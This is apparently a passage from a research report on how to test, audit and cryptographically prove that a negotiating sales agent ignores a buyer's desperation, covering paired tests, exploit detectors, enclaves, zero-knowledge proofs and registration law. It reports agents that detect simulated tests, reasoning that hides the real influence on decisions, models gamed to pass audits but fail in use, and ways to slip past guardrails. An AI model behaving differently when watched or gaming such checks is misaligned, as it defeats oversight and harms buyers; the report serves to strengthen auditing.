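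The tester should also check that the test can detect a failure. Arcuschin and colleagues secretly instructed a model to favour or penalise particular facts, and their method found 85 percent of these planted biases. To do this, a dealer could instruct a copy of its agent to charge stranded buyers 5 percent more. If the test misses the surcharge, a good result for the real agent is weak evidence that the restraint works.

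### What to compare

The tester should measure the other terms of the contract as well as the price, converting delivery charges, extras and payment dates into money where possible. When Cosentino and colleagues gave agents the other side's priorities, the effects were spread across all ten terms of the car sale. The opening offer is also worth recording, since it strongly predicted the final price in those negotiations.

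To test whether an agent pressures the buyer, the tester has to judge the wording of its replies. The tester can use Jiang and colleagues' definition, under which a reply fails if it uses the buyer's situation as a reason to buy or to decide now.

Refusals matter because completed sales can look fair when the agent turns some people away. Suppose the agent always charges $9,000, but sells to 90 of 100 ordinary buyers and only 60 of 100 who mention that money is short. Both groups pay the same price, but the restraint has failed.

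An agent can also appear safe because it never got far enough to do harm. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise in which the Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes tested three agents on 12 workplace tasks. If an agent never sent an email, the evaluators answered "NA" to whether the email leaked anything and left that answer out of the safety score. They also counted the NAs, because an agent that often fails early can get a high score from the few cases that remain. Tests of a sales agent should likewise leave runs that crash before the agent quotes a price out of the safety score, and report how many there were.

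Baek and colleagues judged the whole run, including the agent's tool calls, not just the final reply. Testing a restraint that withholds information requires this, because an agent that opens the customer file has broken the restraint even if it then quotes $9,000. Liu's benchmark uses distinctive invented values, such as an account balance, so that a simple text search can detect disclosures. A dealer could plant such a value in the customer file and search for it in everything the agent received, though this would miss a paraphrase.

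### How many runs

The number of runs depends on the smallest difference the tester wants to detect. Suppose the agent pressures 20 percent of ordinary buyers. The tester wants an 80 percent chance of noticing if the rate for stranded buyers is 30 percent, and accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. The 80 percent is the test's *power*. The number of runs needed in each arm is:

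n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) / 0.1² ≈ 290

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. For prices, the tester uses the difference within each pair. If those differences have a standard deviation of $40, detecting an average gap of $5 takes:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 40² / 5² ≈ 500 pairs

A $5 gap might matter for a grocery order. Haggling over a van could produce a standard deviation of $400. The same 500 pairs would then detect an average gap of $50. Halving the gap the tester wants to detect quadruples the number of pairs needed.

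For yes-or-no outcomes, matching can make the same number of runs more informative. Suppose that in 290 pairs the agent pressures both buyers 42 times, only the stranded buyer 45 times and only the control 16 times. It has then pressured 30 percent of the stranded buyers and 20 percent of the controls. McNemar's test, which Arcuschin and colleagues used, compares only the 45 and 16 pairs in which the agent treated the two buyers differently. A gap that large would arise by chance in about 2 of 10,000 tests, compared with about 50 of 10,000 if the tester ignored the pairing.

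These calculations are for finding a difference, but the operator usually wants to show that there is none. An operator that ran only 20 pairs would probably find no significant difference however the agent behaved. The tester should decide beforehand how large a gap is tolerable and require the whole margin of error to fall within that limit. With 500 pairs and a standard deviation of $40, the margin is about plus or minus $3.50. A measured gap of $1 would pass a $5 limit, since the true gap is probably between −$2.50 and $4.50. A measured gap of $3 would fail, since the true gap could be as large as $6.50.

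An agent can pass every test run and still fail in use. If it fails in 1 percent of conversations, it has about a 5 percent chance of getting through 300 runs without a failure. So after 300 runs with no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 1 percent, which would mean 1,000 failures for an operator with 100,000 conversations a year.

Averages can also hide rare but serious failures. Suppose the agent charges one stranded buyer in 50 an extra $1,800 and treats the rest fairly. The average gap is only $36, and if ordinary haggling adds a standard deviation of $400, detecting that gap would take about 1,350 pairs. But 150 pairs have a 95 percent chance of including at least one $1,800 jump, which is too large to be ordinary variation. The tester should look at the biggest gaps individually and rerun those cases many times.

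Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that covers repeated runs of the same case:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ω² + (σ_A² + σ_B²) / K] / δ²

Here δ is the smallest difference to detect, ω² is how much the true difference varies between cases, σ_A² and σ_B² are how much results vary between runs of the same version, and K is the number of runs of each version on each case. Repeats reduce only the contribution of σ_A² and σ_B². In Miller's example comparing two models on 198 questions, going from one run of each model to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. By the same formula, using those runs on ten times as many questions would lower it to about 4.2. New cases are therefore a better use of runs than repeats, as long as they are easy to write.

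Ten runs of one buyer's message also give less evidence than messages from ten buyers, because the runs are related. Miller found that allowing for related questions made the margin of error up to three times larger, which at worst is like losing eight ninths of the sample. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, accounts for this by resampling whole groups of related runs. Miller advises against the simpler option of turning down the model's *temperature*, which controls how random its replies are, because this changes the behaviour under test.

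Tests of agents that perform many steps may need more repeats than simple question-answering tests. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that detecting a 2 percent improvement takes nine runs per agent at 80 percent power and 15 at 95 percent. A regulator that worries more about missing a bad agent than about the cost of testing might reasonably choose 15 runs.

Finally, making many comparisons raises the chance of a false alarm. Testing five barred facts against four outcomes takes 20 comparisons. If the results were independent, a perfectly restrained agent would have about a 64 percent chance of failing at least one at the 5 percent level. The usual correction divides the 5 percent threshold by 20. With this stricter threshold, detecting the rise from 20 to 30 percent takes about 550 runs per arm instead of 290.

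### Proxies, memory and late disclosures

An ordinary paired test cannot detect a proxy, because it keeps the permitted facts the same in both cases. If the agent quotes $10,800 to everyone who wants a van that weekend, as in the earlier example, both buyers in a pair get that price and the agent passes.

The tester needs to remove the barred fact, such as the buyer's desperation, and vary a permitted one, such as a request for a weekend handover. If that request raises the quote by more than the handover costs, the agent may be using it as a sign of desperation. The tester can also write realistic messages from stranded and ordinary buyers, including all the differences that usually go together, and compare the average prices the agent quotes to each group.

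It is hard to know which cues to test. Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model suggest candidates after reading 30 sample cases, and found influences that nobody had listed in advance. For example, two Gemma models approved formally written loan applications 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points more often than informal ones. Someone testing an agent negotiating a contract for a van might try spelling mistakes, the time a message was sent and words such as "asap".

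To test whether the agent retains information between visits, the tester has each pair of buyers visit twice. On the first visit, only one of them mentions a breakdown. A week later, both send identical messages that do not mention it. If their quotes on the second visit differ, the agent or its records have kept something from the first. The tester must also clear the system between unrelated runs, or the agent could use what it learned from one buyer when dealing with the next.

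Memory can also cause failures within one long conversation. In Das, Sandler and Fioretto (2025), *Disclosure Audits for LLM Agents*, the agent kept the last five exchanges word for word and replaced older ones with a summary. A summary such as "keen to close this week" could preserve a barred fact after the original message was gone. Test conversations should therefore be long enough to trigger summaries.

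Long conversations also reveal failures that short ones miss. Das and colleagues had an AI questioner try to extract private facts from agents told to protect them. The chance of a leak in each exchange was highest after 10 to 20 exchanges. They measured leaks, not prices, but a sales agent's restraint could weaken in the same way. A tester could have the buyer mention the breakdown in the first, fifth or fifteenth message and compare the agent's offers before and after. If the agent had been cutting its price by $100 a round and stopped only for the buyer who mentioned the breakdown, the restraint failed at that point.

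Each failure leaves a different pattern in the results.

| Failure | What the tester sees |
|---|---|
| The barred fact directly raises the price | A gap between matched buyers from the first quote |
| The agent concedes less to the stranded buyer | The same opening offer, then a gap that grows |
| The agent recovers the money elsewhere | The same price but higher charges or worse terms |
| The agent turns some buyers away | The same price in completed sales but fewer sales to one group |
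| A permitted fact acts as a proxy | No gap between matched buyers, but a gap when the permitted fact changes |
| The agent remembers an earlier visit | No gap on a buyer's first visit, but a gap on the second |
| The restraint affects only the price | The same terms but more pressure on the stranded buyer |
| The restraint removes too much | The same terms for both buyers, but missed delivery dates or lost discounts |

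The last pattern appears only if the tester also runs the agent without the restraint.

### What conversations alone reveal

A marketplace, a regulator reading complaints or a browser extension may see an agent's conversations but be unable to run the agent. Jiang and colleagues tested what such an outsider could detect by training small language models to distinguish sales pushes that exploited a customer's disclosed situation from those that did not. Half the test replies were exploitative, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

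The best of the trained detectors was right 79 percent of the time when it read only the assistant's reply, and 83 percent when it also read the customer's message. General-purpose language models without this training averaged at most 62 percent, so a regulator could not rely on one to sort complaints.

The same reply can be harmless or exploitative depending on what the customer said. In a separate test, Jiang and colleagues reversed the customer's disclosure and left the reply unchanged. When this changed the reply's correct label, a detector that read both sides of the conversation was right 96 percent of the time, while one that read only the reply did no better than chance.

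Detection is harder when exploitation is rare. In a more realistic mix, 9.1 percent of replies were exploitative. In 1,000 such replies, the best detector's error rates imply that it would catch about 61 of the 91 exploitative ones and wrongly flag about 32 others. That accuracy is good enough to choose conversations for a person to read, but not to impose fines automatically.

The detectors also missed more exploitative pushes aimed at the customers who most need protection. With the open-source assistants, the detector missed 29 percent of these pushes when customers said money was tight, compared with 10 percent when they said it was not an issue. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a comforting reply and an exploitative one may use mostly the same words.

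Jiang and colleagues measured the chance that a detector would rank a random exploitative reply above a random acceptable one, where guessing would score 50 percent. The score fell from 84 to 73 percent for a type of vulnerability missing from the training data. A broken-down van is not among the four types they studied, so a detector might do worse on it.

Tracing a push to the operator is even harder. When the operator had openly set a goal, the detectors scored about 95 percent on open-source models at distinguishing the resulting pushes from those a model made unprompted. When the operator told the assistant to hide the goal, the score fell to 61 percent, and to 53 percent on closed-source models that the detectors had not been trained on. Two people who tried the same task on 50 hidden-goal replies were right 56 and 66 percent of the time. Training the detectors on several styles of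 instruction, including hidden goals, raised the score on closed-source models to 84 percent, but an auditor may not know how a particular operator hides its goals.

An outsider may therefore be able to show that an assistant exploited a buyer, but not that the dealer told it to. Proof of exploitation would be enough under a law based only on effects. These detectors, however, flag exploitative wording, and a polite quote of $10,800 contains none. To find out whether the price depends on the buyer, an outsider has to compare it with the prices other people are quoted.

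### What price audits can prove

Consumer groups make such comparisons by sending many people to the same seller at once. In September 2025, Groundwork Collaborative, Consumer Reports and More Perfect Union had 437 volunteers look up the same groceries on Instacart in five coordinated tests. Of the items tested, 74 percent had more than one price, according to Groundwork Collaborative's report, *Same Cart Different Price* (2025). The gap between the highest and lowest prices for those items averaged 13 percent. At a Safeway in Seattle, the same basket cost $114.34, $119.85 or $123.93.

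The researchers ruled out several ordinary explanations. The volunteers all checked the same store at the same time, and they chose pickup, which removed differences in delivery costs. In one test they sat in the same room, and the results were no different.

But none of this shows that Instacart used personal data. Instacart said it assigned customers to its price experiments at random, and the researchers' results are consistent with that. When they compared prices by age, race, gender, income and, in some tests, past use of Instacart, they found only small differences that could be due to chance.

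It does not prove the company's account either. Only 193 submissions were usable, and even a comparison between two equal halves would reliably detect only gaps of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. The survey also could not cover everything a company might know about a shopper. Gardner and Gedye (2026), in slides with the same title as the report, point out that patents held by Instacart and its pricing subsidiary mention purchase history, household size and income. Instacart replied that the patents use "overly broad language to preserve optionality". The patents show that the company considered using such information, but they don't show that it did so with these shoppers.

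Prices that change quickly are even harder to interpret. Consumer Reports (2026) audited Uber and Lyft and found at least two groups of prices on all 30 routes tested. The median gap between the highest and lowest groups was 42.4 percent, according to Consumer Reports' account of the project. The 174 volunteers booked within a few minutes of one another, often within the same minute. Fox LA's *Same rides, different prices* reports that both companies objected that the rides were not equivalent, and that Lyft said two minutes can make a big difference. The companies deny using personal data to set base fares but acknowledge using it for discounts and promotions.

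A better audit could have each volunteer flip a coin, before contacting the seller's agent, to decide whether to mention a breakdown. Random price experiments and changes in demand would then affect both groups equally on average. If these influences made prices vary with a standard deviation of 3 percent, about 140 volunteers per group would be enough to detect an average price gap of 1 percent.

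This works for facts that a buyer can mention or withhold. It is much harder for purchased data, because volunteers cannot easily randomise their shopping history or income. Evidence from inside the system, such as logs or a cryptographic proof, could show more directly which data entered the pricing process.

### Why a good result may not last outside the test

An agent may behave better when it detects that it is being tested. Baek and colleagues found signs that agents had detected the simulation, even though the evaluators had used realistic tools, left irrelevant data in place, adjusted timestamps and disguised local web addresses and file paths. Sending a sales agent hundreds of nearly identical messages about broken vans would make the test even easier to detect.

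Mixing test messages with ordinary customer traffic would make it harder for the agent to recognise them. The tester should also compare the results with prices from real sales. If the agent treats test buyers equally but real buyers who mention emergencies pay $500 more than other real buyers for similar vans, the test has probably missed something. The difference could have an innocent cause, such as a greater need for fast delivery, so the tester would have to investigate.

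Reading the agent's written reasoning cannot reliably replace a paired test. In one of Arcuschin and colleagues' examples, Claude Sonnet 4 assessed two loan applications with the same finances but different statements about the applicant's religion. It rejected one, citing the applicant's debts, and approved the other, saying that good credit outweighed the same debts. Neither explanation mentioned religion. Over 2,500 pairs, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the responses where its decision changed.

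Each of the seven models in the study had at least one such influence that its reasoning rarely cited. Grok 4.1 Fast discussed applicants' backgrounds much more openly than the others, sometimes adding that the background was irrelevant. Neither such a statement nor silence proves that the fact had no effect. These models were old by late 2026, and newer ones may explain themselves differently. A monitor that searches a sales agent's reasoning for mentions of the breakdown could still catch careless failures.

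## Proving the restraint to the other party or a regulator

The dealer quotes the van buyer $9,000 and promises that its agent did not use the breakdown to set the price. A dealer that had switched its filter off could make the same promise. The buyer cannot see the agent's instructions or data, and the dealer has good reasons to keep them private, because they reveal its lowest price and other customers' details. Even if the dealer published the instructions, the buyer could not tell whether the live agent used them.

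Regulators usually ask for documents as proof. *ZK-SR117* (Uddin, Orpita and colleagues, 2026) describes how American banks send examiners reports on their lending models, and often the models and customer records too. Preparing and reviewing this evidence can take about three months, and everyone who handles it could leak it. Newer methods try to give outsiders evidence without revealing confidential information.

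### Logs and inspections

The easiest evidence to produce is a log of what the agent received and offered. But operators can edit, shorten or reorder most agent logs, as Wang and colleagues point out. Developers can still use such a log to find their own mistakes, but it proves nothing against the operator.

A *hash chain* makes later changes to a log detectable. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and even a tiny change to the data produces a different code. Each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so an altered entry no longer matches the hash stored in the next one. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) uses such a log for agents that work across organisations. Each signed entry records the agent, the model, the time, the tool the agent called and a hash of what it sent to the tool.

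The operator holds the signing key, so it could still rebuild the whole chain with false entries. The dealer can rule this out by sending each buyer the latest hash with the quote, because a rebuilt chain would not match it.

A chain cannot reveal an event that the operator never logged. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) proposes choosing in advance which kinds of action need an entry, then making a fixed record of who acted, the inputs and outputs, and the order of events. The dealer's list would have to include every data lookup, because a log of quotes alone would not show that the agent had opened the customer file. Even then, a salesperson could look up the buyer on a separate computer.

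An outside inspector can search for such gaps, read the instructions and run paired tests. This requires full access, and the findings may be out of date the next day. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) describes a way to reduce the number of tests the auditor has to run. The auditor picks random cases, the owner runs the model on all of them and reports the results, and the auditor rechecks only a few. To estimate a failure rate to within *g*, the auditor needs roughly 1/*g*² cases but rechecks only about 1/*g* of them. For a tolerance of 5 percentage points, that is on the order of 400 cases and 20 rechecks. The method assumes that the owner has not seen the cases beforehand and does not change the model during the audit.

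### How remote attestation works

Remote attestation lets the buyer check which program handled a message without inspecting the dealer's computer. For a filter that removes barred facts, it would work like this:

1. The filter's developer publishes the code, so anyone can calculate the hash of the finished program.
2. The dealer loads the program into an enclave. The hardware calculates the program's hash as it loads, which engineers call the *measurement*.
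3. The buyer's software sends the message with a *nonce*, a random number that it has never used before.
4. The program produces a reply and requests an attestation. The hardware signs a document containing the measurement, the nonce, and a hash of the message and reply.
5. The buyer's software checks that the signature traces back to the hardware maker or cloud provider, that the measurement matches the published program, and that the nonce and the other hash are correct.

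If the dealer changes one line of the filter, the measurement no longer matches. The nonce stops the dealer from reusing an old attestation. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes the same precaution. A large language model also needs graphics processors (GPUs). *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that Nvidia's GPUs can produce their own attestation reports and encrypt their connection to the enclave.

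The buyer still has to trust others. For AMD's version, *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) lists AMD itself, its firmware, standard cryptography and whoever physically houses the machine. Researchers disclosed two attacks in 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that require physical access. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that both extract secrets through a device inserted between the memory modules and their slots. If the secrets included the signing key, the attacker could forge attestations. An enclave in the dealer's own office is therefore weak evidence, since the dealer has a reason to cheat. An enclave in a guarded data centre run by a cloud company is much better evidence.

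### Proving that a filter ran

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents a working system of this kind. A wrapper program handles everything going into and out of the agent. Inside the wrapper is an open-source guardrail, a program that checks or blocks what the agent receives, does or writes. The hardware measures the wrapper and the guardrail but not the agent, which the developer loads afterwards, so the agent's instructions stay secret.

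The system ran on Amazon's cloud with an agent that used GPT-5.1 and answered people on Telegram. Users could ask for a proof in the chat. The checks caught all 10 changes to the guardrail's code, all 100 altered attestations and all 100 altered replies.

The guardrails and replies took 25 to 38 percent longer with an enclave than without one. Creating an attestation added about a tenth of a second, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. The server cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, about 18 times as much, because everything the guardrail needs has to fit in the enclave's memory. That comes to $4.61 a day, a small expense for a van dealer.

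Jin and colleagues warn that proving the guardrail ran does not prove that the agent is safe. One of their guardrails caught only 54 percent of unsafe content in their tests. A dishonest developer can also study the guardrail's published code to find ways around it. For example, a dealer's agent could ask buyers to "reply 1 if you need the van this week". A filter that removes mentions of deadlines might let the "1" through.

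A bigger gap is that information can reach the agent by another route. Jin and colleagues assume that the developer can read the messages, since the developer usually runs the account that receives them. A dealer could therefore read about the breakdown before the message reaches the enclave and mention it in the agent's private instructions. The filter would still remove the breakdown from the message and the attestation would still be valid, but the agent would quote $10,800.

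To close this gap, the buyer's software would have to encrypt each message so that only the enclave could read it. The measured program would also have to list every data source the agent may use, and the dealer would have to fix the agent's instructions before the conversation starts. Jin and colleagues suggest loading the agent only as text instructions, because an agent that can run commands inside the enclave might bypass the guardrail.

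Nguyen and Husain show how another organisation could check the instructions without reading them. The agent's organisation registers a hash of the approved instructions, and each request carries a report of the current hash. In their simulation, this check stopped every attempt to change the instructions, compared with 27 percent with no defences. But the report comes from the computer that runs the agent, so a dishonest operator could falsify it. The dealer would need an enclave to make the report credible.

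Even a complete list of sources doesn't show what they contain. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) explains that a trusted program can prove which website it took data from, but not that the data are correct. If the agent gets the van's market value from the dealer's own server, the dealer can raise that value to $10,800 after hearing about the breakdown. An independent valuation guide would be safer.

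### Linking a test result to the live agent

A buyer may care less about which filter ran than about whether the agent has passed a test. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) use enclaves to link a test result to the model that later answers customers:

1. If the model is too large for the enclave, the provider compresses it there, and the hardware attests that the smaller version came from the original.
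2. The provider loads the model and the auditor loads the test, both encrypted so that neither side sees the other's material. The enclave runs the test and publishes the score in a public log, with hashes of the model and the test.
3. When a customer uses the service, a fresh enclave accepts the model only if its hash matches the log. Each reply comes with an attestation linking it to the model, the customer's message and the test score.

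For the van dealer, the test could be a set of paired messages, scored by the average price gap between stranded and ordinary buyers. The hash would have to cover the agent's instructions and the pricing code as well as the model, because one sentence added to the instructions could change the prices. The dealer would need a new test after every change. A proof that a particular filter ran avoids this, since the dealer can update the agent without changing the filter.

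The prototype ran a compressed 8-billion-parameter Llama model on ordinary processors and was slow. It produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) per second, so a 100-token reply would take about 54 seconds. A GPU without an enclave produced 202 tokens per second. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 on the prototype and $0.12 on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect GPUs that support enclaves to cut the overhead to as little as fivefold.

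### Zero-knowledge proofs of fairness

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a hardware maker. The operator first publishes a *commitment*, a code that fixes the model without revealing it, and then proves a statement about the committed model. Uddin and colleagues consider enclaves faster and easier to use today, and see choosing between enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs as a policy decision.

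Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *FAIRZK*, prove that a model treats two groups similarly. Their main measure is the difference in how often each group gets a favourable decision:

Δ = |Pr(favourable | group 0) − Pr(favourable | group 1)|

Proving the model's decision for each person in a dataset is slow. Zhang and colleagues estimate that an earlier system of this kind would need 343,000 seconds for a network with 62,000 parameters. FairZK instead uses the model's parameters and summary statistics about the groups to calculate an upper limit on the difference. It took 343 seconds for a network with 47 million parameters.

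With a simple price formula, summary statistics can be enough to calculate the average price gap between two groups. In the earlier proxy example, the agent added $1,800 for anyone who wanted a van that weekend, which was 75 percent of stranded buyers and 5 percent of the others. The average gap is therefore $1,800 × (0.75 − 0.05) = $1,260, calculated without running the formula on any customer. A proof based on this calculation can expose a proxy that a proof of filtering would miss. For a neural network, the calculation gives only an upper limit, which may be well above the true gap. It also needs reliable statistics. Zhang and colleagues suggest census data, but a census doesn't record what share of stranded buyers want a van that weekend.

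Uddin and colleagues worked from individual records instead. They split 32,768 real American mortgage applications into 32 batches and proved the approval gap for each batch in under 4 seconds. The combined result was within 0.0029 of the true gap in their test data. They built two of the nine checks in their design and tested one type of model. Drawing the sample from an unpredictable public source, so that the bank cannot influence it, is still only a proposal. They also found that a placeholder code in the data had distorted the fairness figure, a problem that a valid proof would not have revealed.

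These systems prove statistics about groups. In the van example with four buyers, prices were equal across groups, but the most desperate buyer could still pay their full limit. The systems also cover models that make yes-or-no decisions, not agents that negotiate in free text.

### How close this is to a negotiating language model

Cryptographers can now prove that a committed language model produced a particular reply, which until recently seemed impractical for large models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which does this without revealing the model. According to Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, FlashProve works on a model with 400.7 billion parameters, about 8,500 times as many as FairZK's largest model. It handles passages of 1,024 tokens, and by default each proof checks only one token of the output. According to Song (2026),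 in *FlashProve-Next*, proving takes 71 to 93 times as long as a normal system takes to read the same text.

Solberg's own system, Sable, proves a whole reply. For a model with 32 billion parameters, it took 92.5 seconds and cost 6.4 cents to prove a sequence of 4,096 tokens. At that rate, an auditor could get proofs for all 1,000 quotes in a 500-pair test in about 26 hours on one GPU for $64, which even a fairly small operator could afford. Checking them would take about another five hours. But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, so it suits models that are already public, and the auditor has to see the full prompt, including the dealer's instructions.

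Song's design keeps those instructions hidden and commits the operator to them. To save time, it checks only a random sample of the computation. By default, it may accept a reply in which just under half of the tokens break the committed rules. It can still catch an operator that secretly uses a cheaper model, but it could miss a change from $9,000 to $10,800, which alters only a few tokens. Song states that the design doesn't cover such small changes or check whether data from outside tools is true.

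These systems could make the results of a paired test trustworthy and then show that the model tested is the one answering real buyers, but none of them proves that an agent ignores a buyer's desperation.

### Passing the audit and cheating anyway

An operator can defeat a certificate without breaking the cryptography. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows how a provider can do this if it sees the audit data before committing to its model. The provider trains the model to give the right answers on the audit cases and surrounds those cases with near-copies that have the answers it wants. In one attack, a model was over 99 percent accurate in the audit but under 30 percent accurate on fresh data. In another, the gap between two groups was close to 0 in the audit but close to 1, the worst possible value, in use.

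Most of these experiments used decision trees, but early results suggest that the attack also works on neural networks. Six of the nine published certification schemes that the researchers examined were at least partly vulnerable. A van dealer that had the auditor's test messages in advance could train its agent to quote $9,000 in reply to them and $10,800 to every other stranded buyer.

The remedy is for the provider to commit to the model before the auditor draws fresh cases, and then to prove the model's results on those cases. Suppose the auditor sets a limit on the model's error rate. With 10,000 fresh cases, a model whose true error rate is more than 4 percentage points above the limit has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing. With 40,000 cases, that margin shrinks to 2 points. The auditor cannot safely reuse the cases, because the provider has now seen them.

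Swapping the model after the audit is even simpler. A commitment prevents this only if every later reply comes with a proof or attestation that refers to the same commitment. Otherwise, the operator can use the approved agent for the audit and another for sales, or switch to the approved agent whenever it recognises an auditor.

Auditors can make their tests harder to recognise. *CertClaim* (2026), which checks whether coding services run the model they advertise, recommends taking test tasks from the same projects as ordinary customers' requests. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) has the provider answer a large set of cases without knowing which ones the auditor will use. A provider that wants to hide unfair treatment must then falsify many more answers and is therefore easier to catch.

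### Comparing the evidence

| Method | What it establishes | Whom one must trust | Cost | What it cannot exclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary log | What the operator says happened | The operator | Very low | Edited or missing entries |
| Hash-chained log, with hashes sent to outsiders | That nobody changed the entries later | The operator, to log everything | Low | Unlogged lookups |
| Third-party inspection | How the system worked during the visit | The inspector | High: staff time and access to secrets | Later changes; anything the operator hid |
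| Attestation | Which program handled a message | The hardware maker and whoever houses the machine | 25–38% delay and an 18-fold server price in Jin and colleagues' test | Barred facts arriving by an unmeasured route |
| Attestable audit | That the live model is the one with the published score | The same, plus whoever designed the test | About 48 times the cost per token in the prototype | Failures the test missed |
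| Zero-knowledge proof | That a committed model gave a result or meets a stated limit | The cryptography and whoever supplied the data | From seconds for a small model to about 90 times normal computation for a large one | False inputs; unfairness the statistic does not measure |

For van sales, attestation of a small pricing program is probably the best value. A regulator that suspects a large operator would still need an inspector, because only a person with access can look for systems that the operator left out of the proof.

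### Why non-use is harder to prove

Proof that a program ran covers one event, so it doesn't by itself establish non-interference, which is a claim about every pair of conversations the agent could have had. If the stranded buyer gets a quote of $9,000, even a perfect record of the conversation can't show whether the agent ignores breakdowns or raises the price for only half of the people who mention one.

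The operator can avoid the problem by proving a property of the program instead of the conversation. This is realistic for a pricing component that accepts only a stock number, a delivery distance and a payment method. Anyone can read its code and see that no field carries the buyer's circumstances. Teuber and Beckert's analysis of German payroll software shows that automatic tools can make this check on a larger program. An attestation then shows that the checked component set the price. A language model that reads free text is far harder to analyse. Its training may also have taught it to exploit buyers, and a proof that it produced a reply would not reveal this. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) explains that the check on such a proof passes whenever some set of committed parameters gives that output.

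The facts may also influence the price before the program runs, as when a salesperson hears about the breakdown and edits the stock record. A proof about the software cannot rule this out, but the dealer can do so by committing to prices before buyers ask. Each morning, the dealer could publish a hash of every van's stock number and price in a public log, mixing in a random number so that nobody can guess the price from the hash. When a buyer asks about a van, the dealer reveals the price and the random number, and the buyer's software recalculates the hash. If it matches the published one, the price was set before the buyer's message arrived and cannot depend on it. Advertising the prices would work just as well, but businesses that negotiate supply contracts often want to keep theirs private.

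The log must allow only one entry per van per day, or the dealer could commit to both $9,000 and $10,800 and reveal whichever suited the buyer. Even then, the log would not help if the dealer had bought data about the breakdown the night before and expected the buyer to call.

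## Making the restraint a condition of registration or deployment

A van dealer has little reason to install a restraint that costs it $1,800 whenever it protects a stranded buyer. A government could give the dealer a reason by requiring agents to pass a test before they enter the market. Several recent proposals would require AI agents or their providers to register before doing business, and China already makes some companies file their algorithms. None of these schemes makes a bar on using counterparty-specific information a condition of entry. Most protect the agent's own user or help people find whoever is responsible for an agent, but some would be fairly easy to extend to include such a bar.

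### Senator Warner's bill

The most detailed American scheme is the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026). Senator Mark Warner released it as a discussion draft on 29 June and introduced it on 21 July as part of a larger package, described in the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reports that the bill is pending in the Senate's commerce committee.

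The June draft covers agents that act for a user on an online platform with more than 50 million American customers. Platforms of that size would have to admit the agents their users choose, but each agent's provider would first have to register with the FTC. Registration has four stages:

1. The provider registers, possibly just by stating that it meets the requirements.
2. Within 180 days, the FTC or an independent certifying body evaluates the registration.
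3. Certifying bodies publish standards at least as strict as the draft's own duties and reassess agents periodically. A certificate creates a presumption that the agent complies, which an opponent can rebut.
4. If a provider or its agent breaks the duties, the FTC can remove the provider from the register. Platforms may shut out agents from unregistered providers, and fines count each affected user as a separate violation.

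An agent could apparently do business for up to six months before anyone except its provider had checked it.

The agent owes these duties to its user. It may not enrich itself at the user's expense, cause the user foreseeable harm or depart from the user's directions. When a dealer sells vans through a large marketplace, the dealer is the user. If the dealer had told its agent to get the highest possible price, an agent that quoted the stranded buyer $9,000 would arguably be the disloyal one. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner's summary, *AI AGENT Act*, lists protecting businesses and online services from abusive agents among the bill's aims, but the draft contains no duty to deal fairly with the other side.

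One clause might incidentally help the buyer. The agent may use personal data "accessed on a user's behalf" only as reasonably necessary for the service the user has delegated. The draft defines such data as information linked to "a specific person", who need not be the agent's own user, so a buyer's message about a breakdown could qualify. The dealer would answer that getting a good price is the service it delegated. The clause would be more useful against an agent that kept the message to sell it or to build a profile of the buyer.

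This scheme could include the bar without a new duty in the Act. A certifying body may set standards that go beyond the Act's duties, although a provider that disliked them could choose another certifier. The FTC may also set special terms for particular commercial settings that affect privacy and financial security, and the draft does not limit this power to protecting the user's own privacy and security. A duty written by Congress would be much harder to challenge. Congress would also have to state that the duty overrides the user's directions, or every registered sales agent would face two conflicting obligations.

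Even the existing duties may be hard to enforce. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, doubts that providers can fully control their agents or that auditors can verify an agent's loyalty. It is hard to tell whether an agent favoured itself or misjudged what its user wanted. A bar on using the buyer's desperation is easier to check in this respect, because the tester can compare two prices without deciding what anyone wanted.

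### Registries that identify the agent and its owner

Other proposals are mainly about tracing agents. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a design from a workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies and regulators. A third-party registry would give an agent an identifier that, like a licence plate, would not reveal the owner's name, though the registry could. A fuller *agent profile* would list the models the agent uses, the tests it has taken, whom it acts for and what it may do. Counterparties could ignore the identifier and profile, check only that the identifier exists, or ask for particular details. The scheme needs no new law, and the result of a paired test would fit easily into the profile.

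*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a restraint on information by suggesting certificates that cover what data an agent is collecting and which tools it can use. A certificate could confirm that a dealer's agent cannot open the customer file. It would not cover what buyers reveal in conversation, and it would only describe the agent, not make the restraint a requirement for entry.

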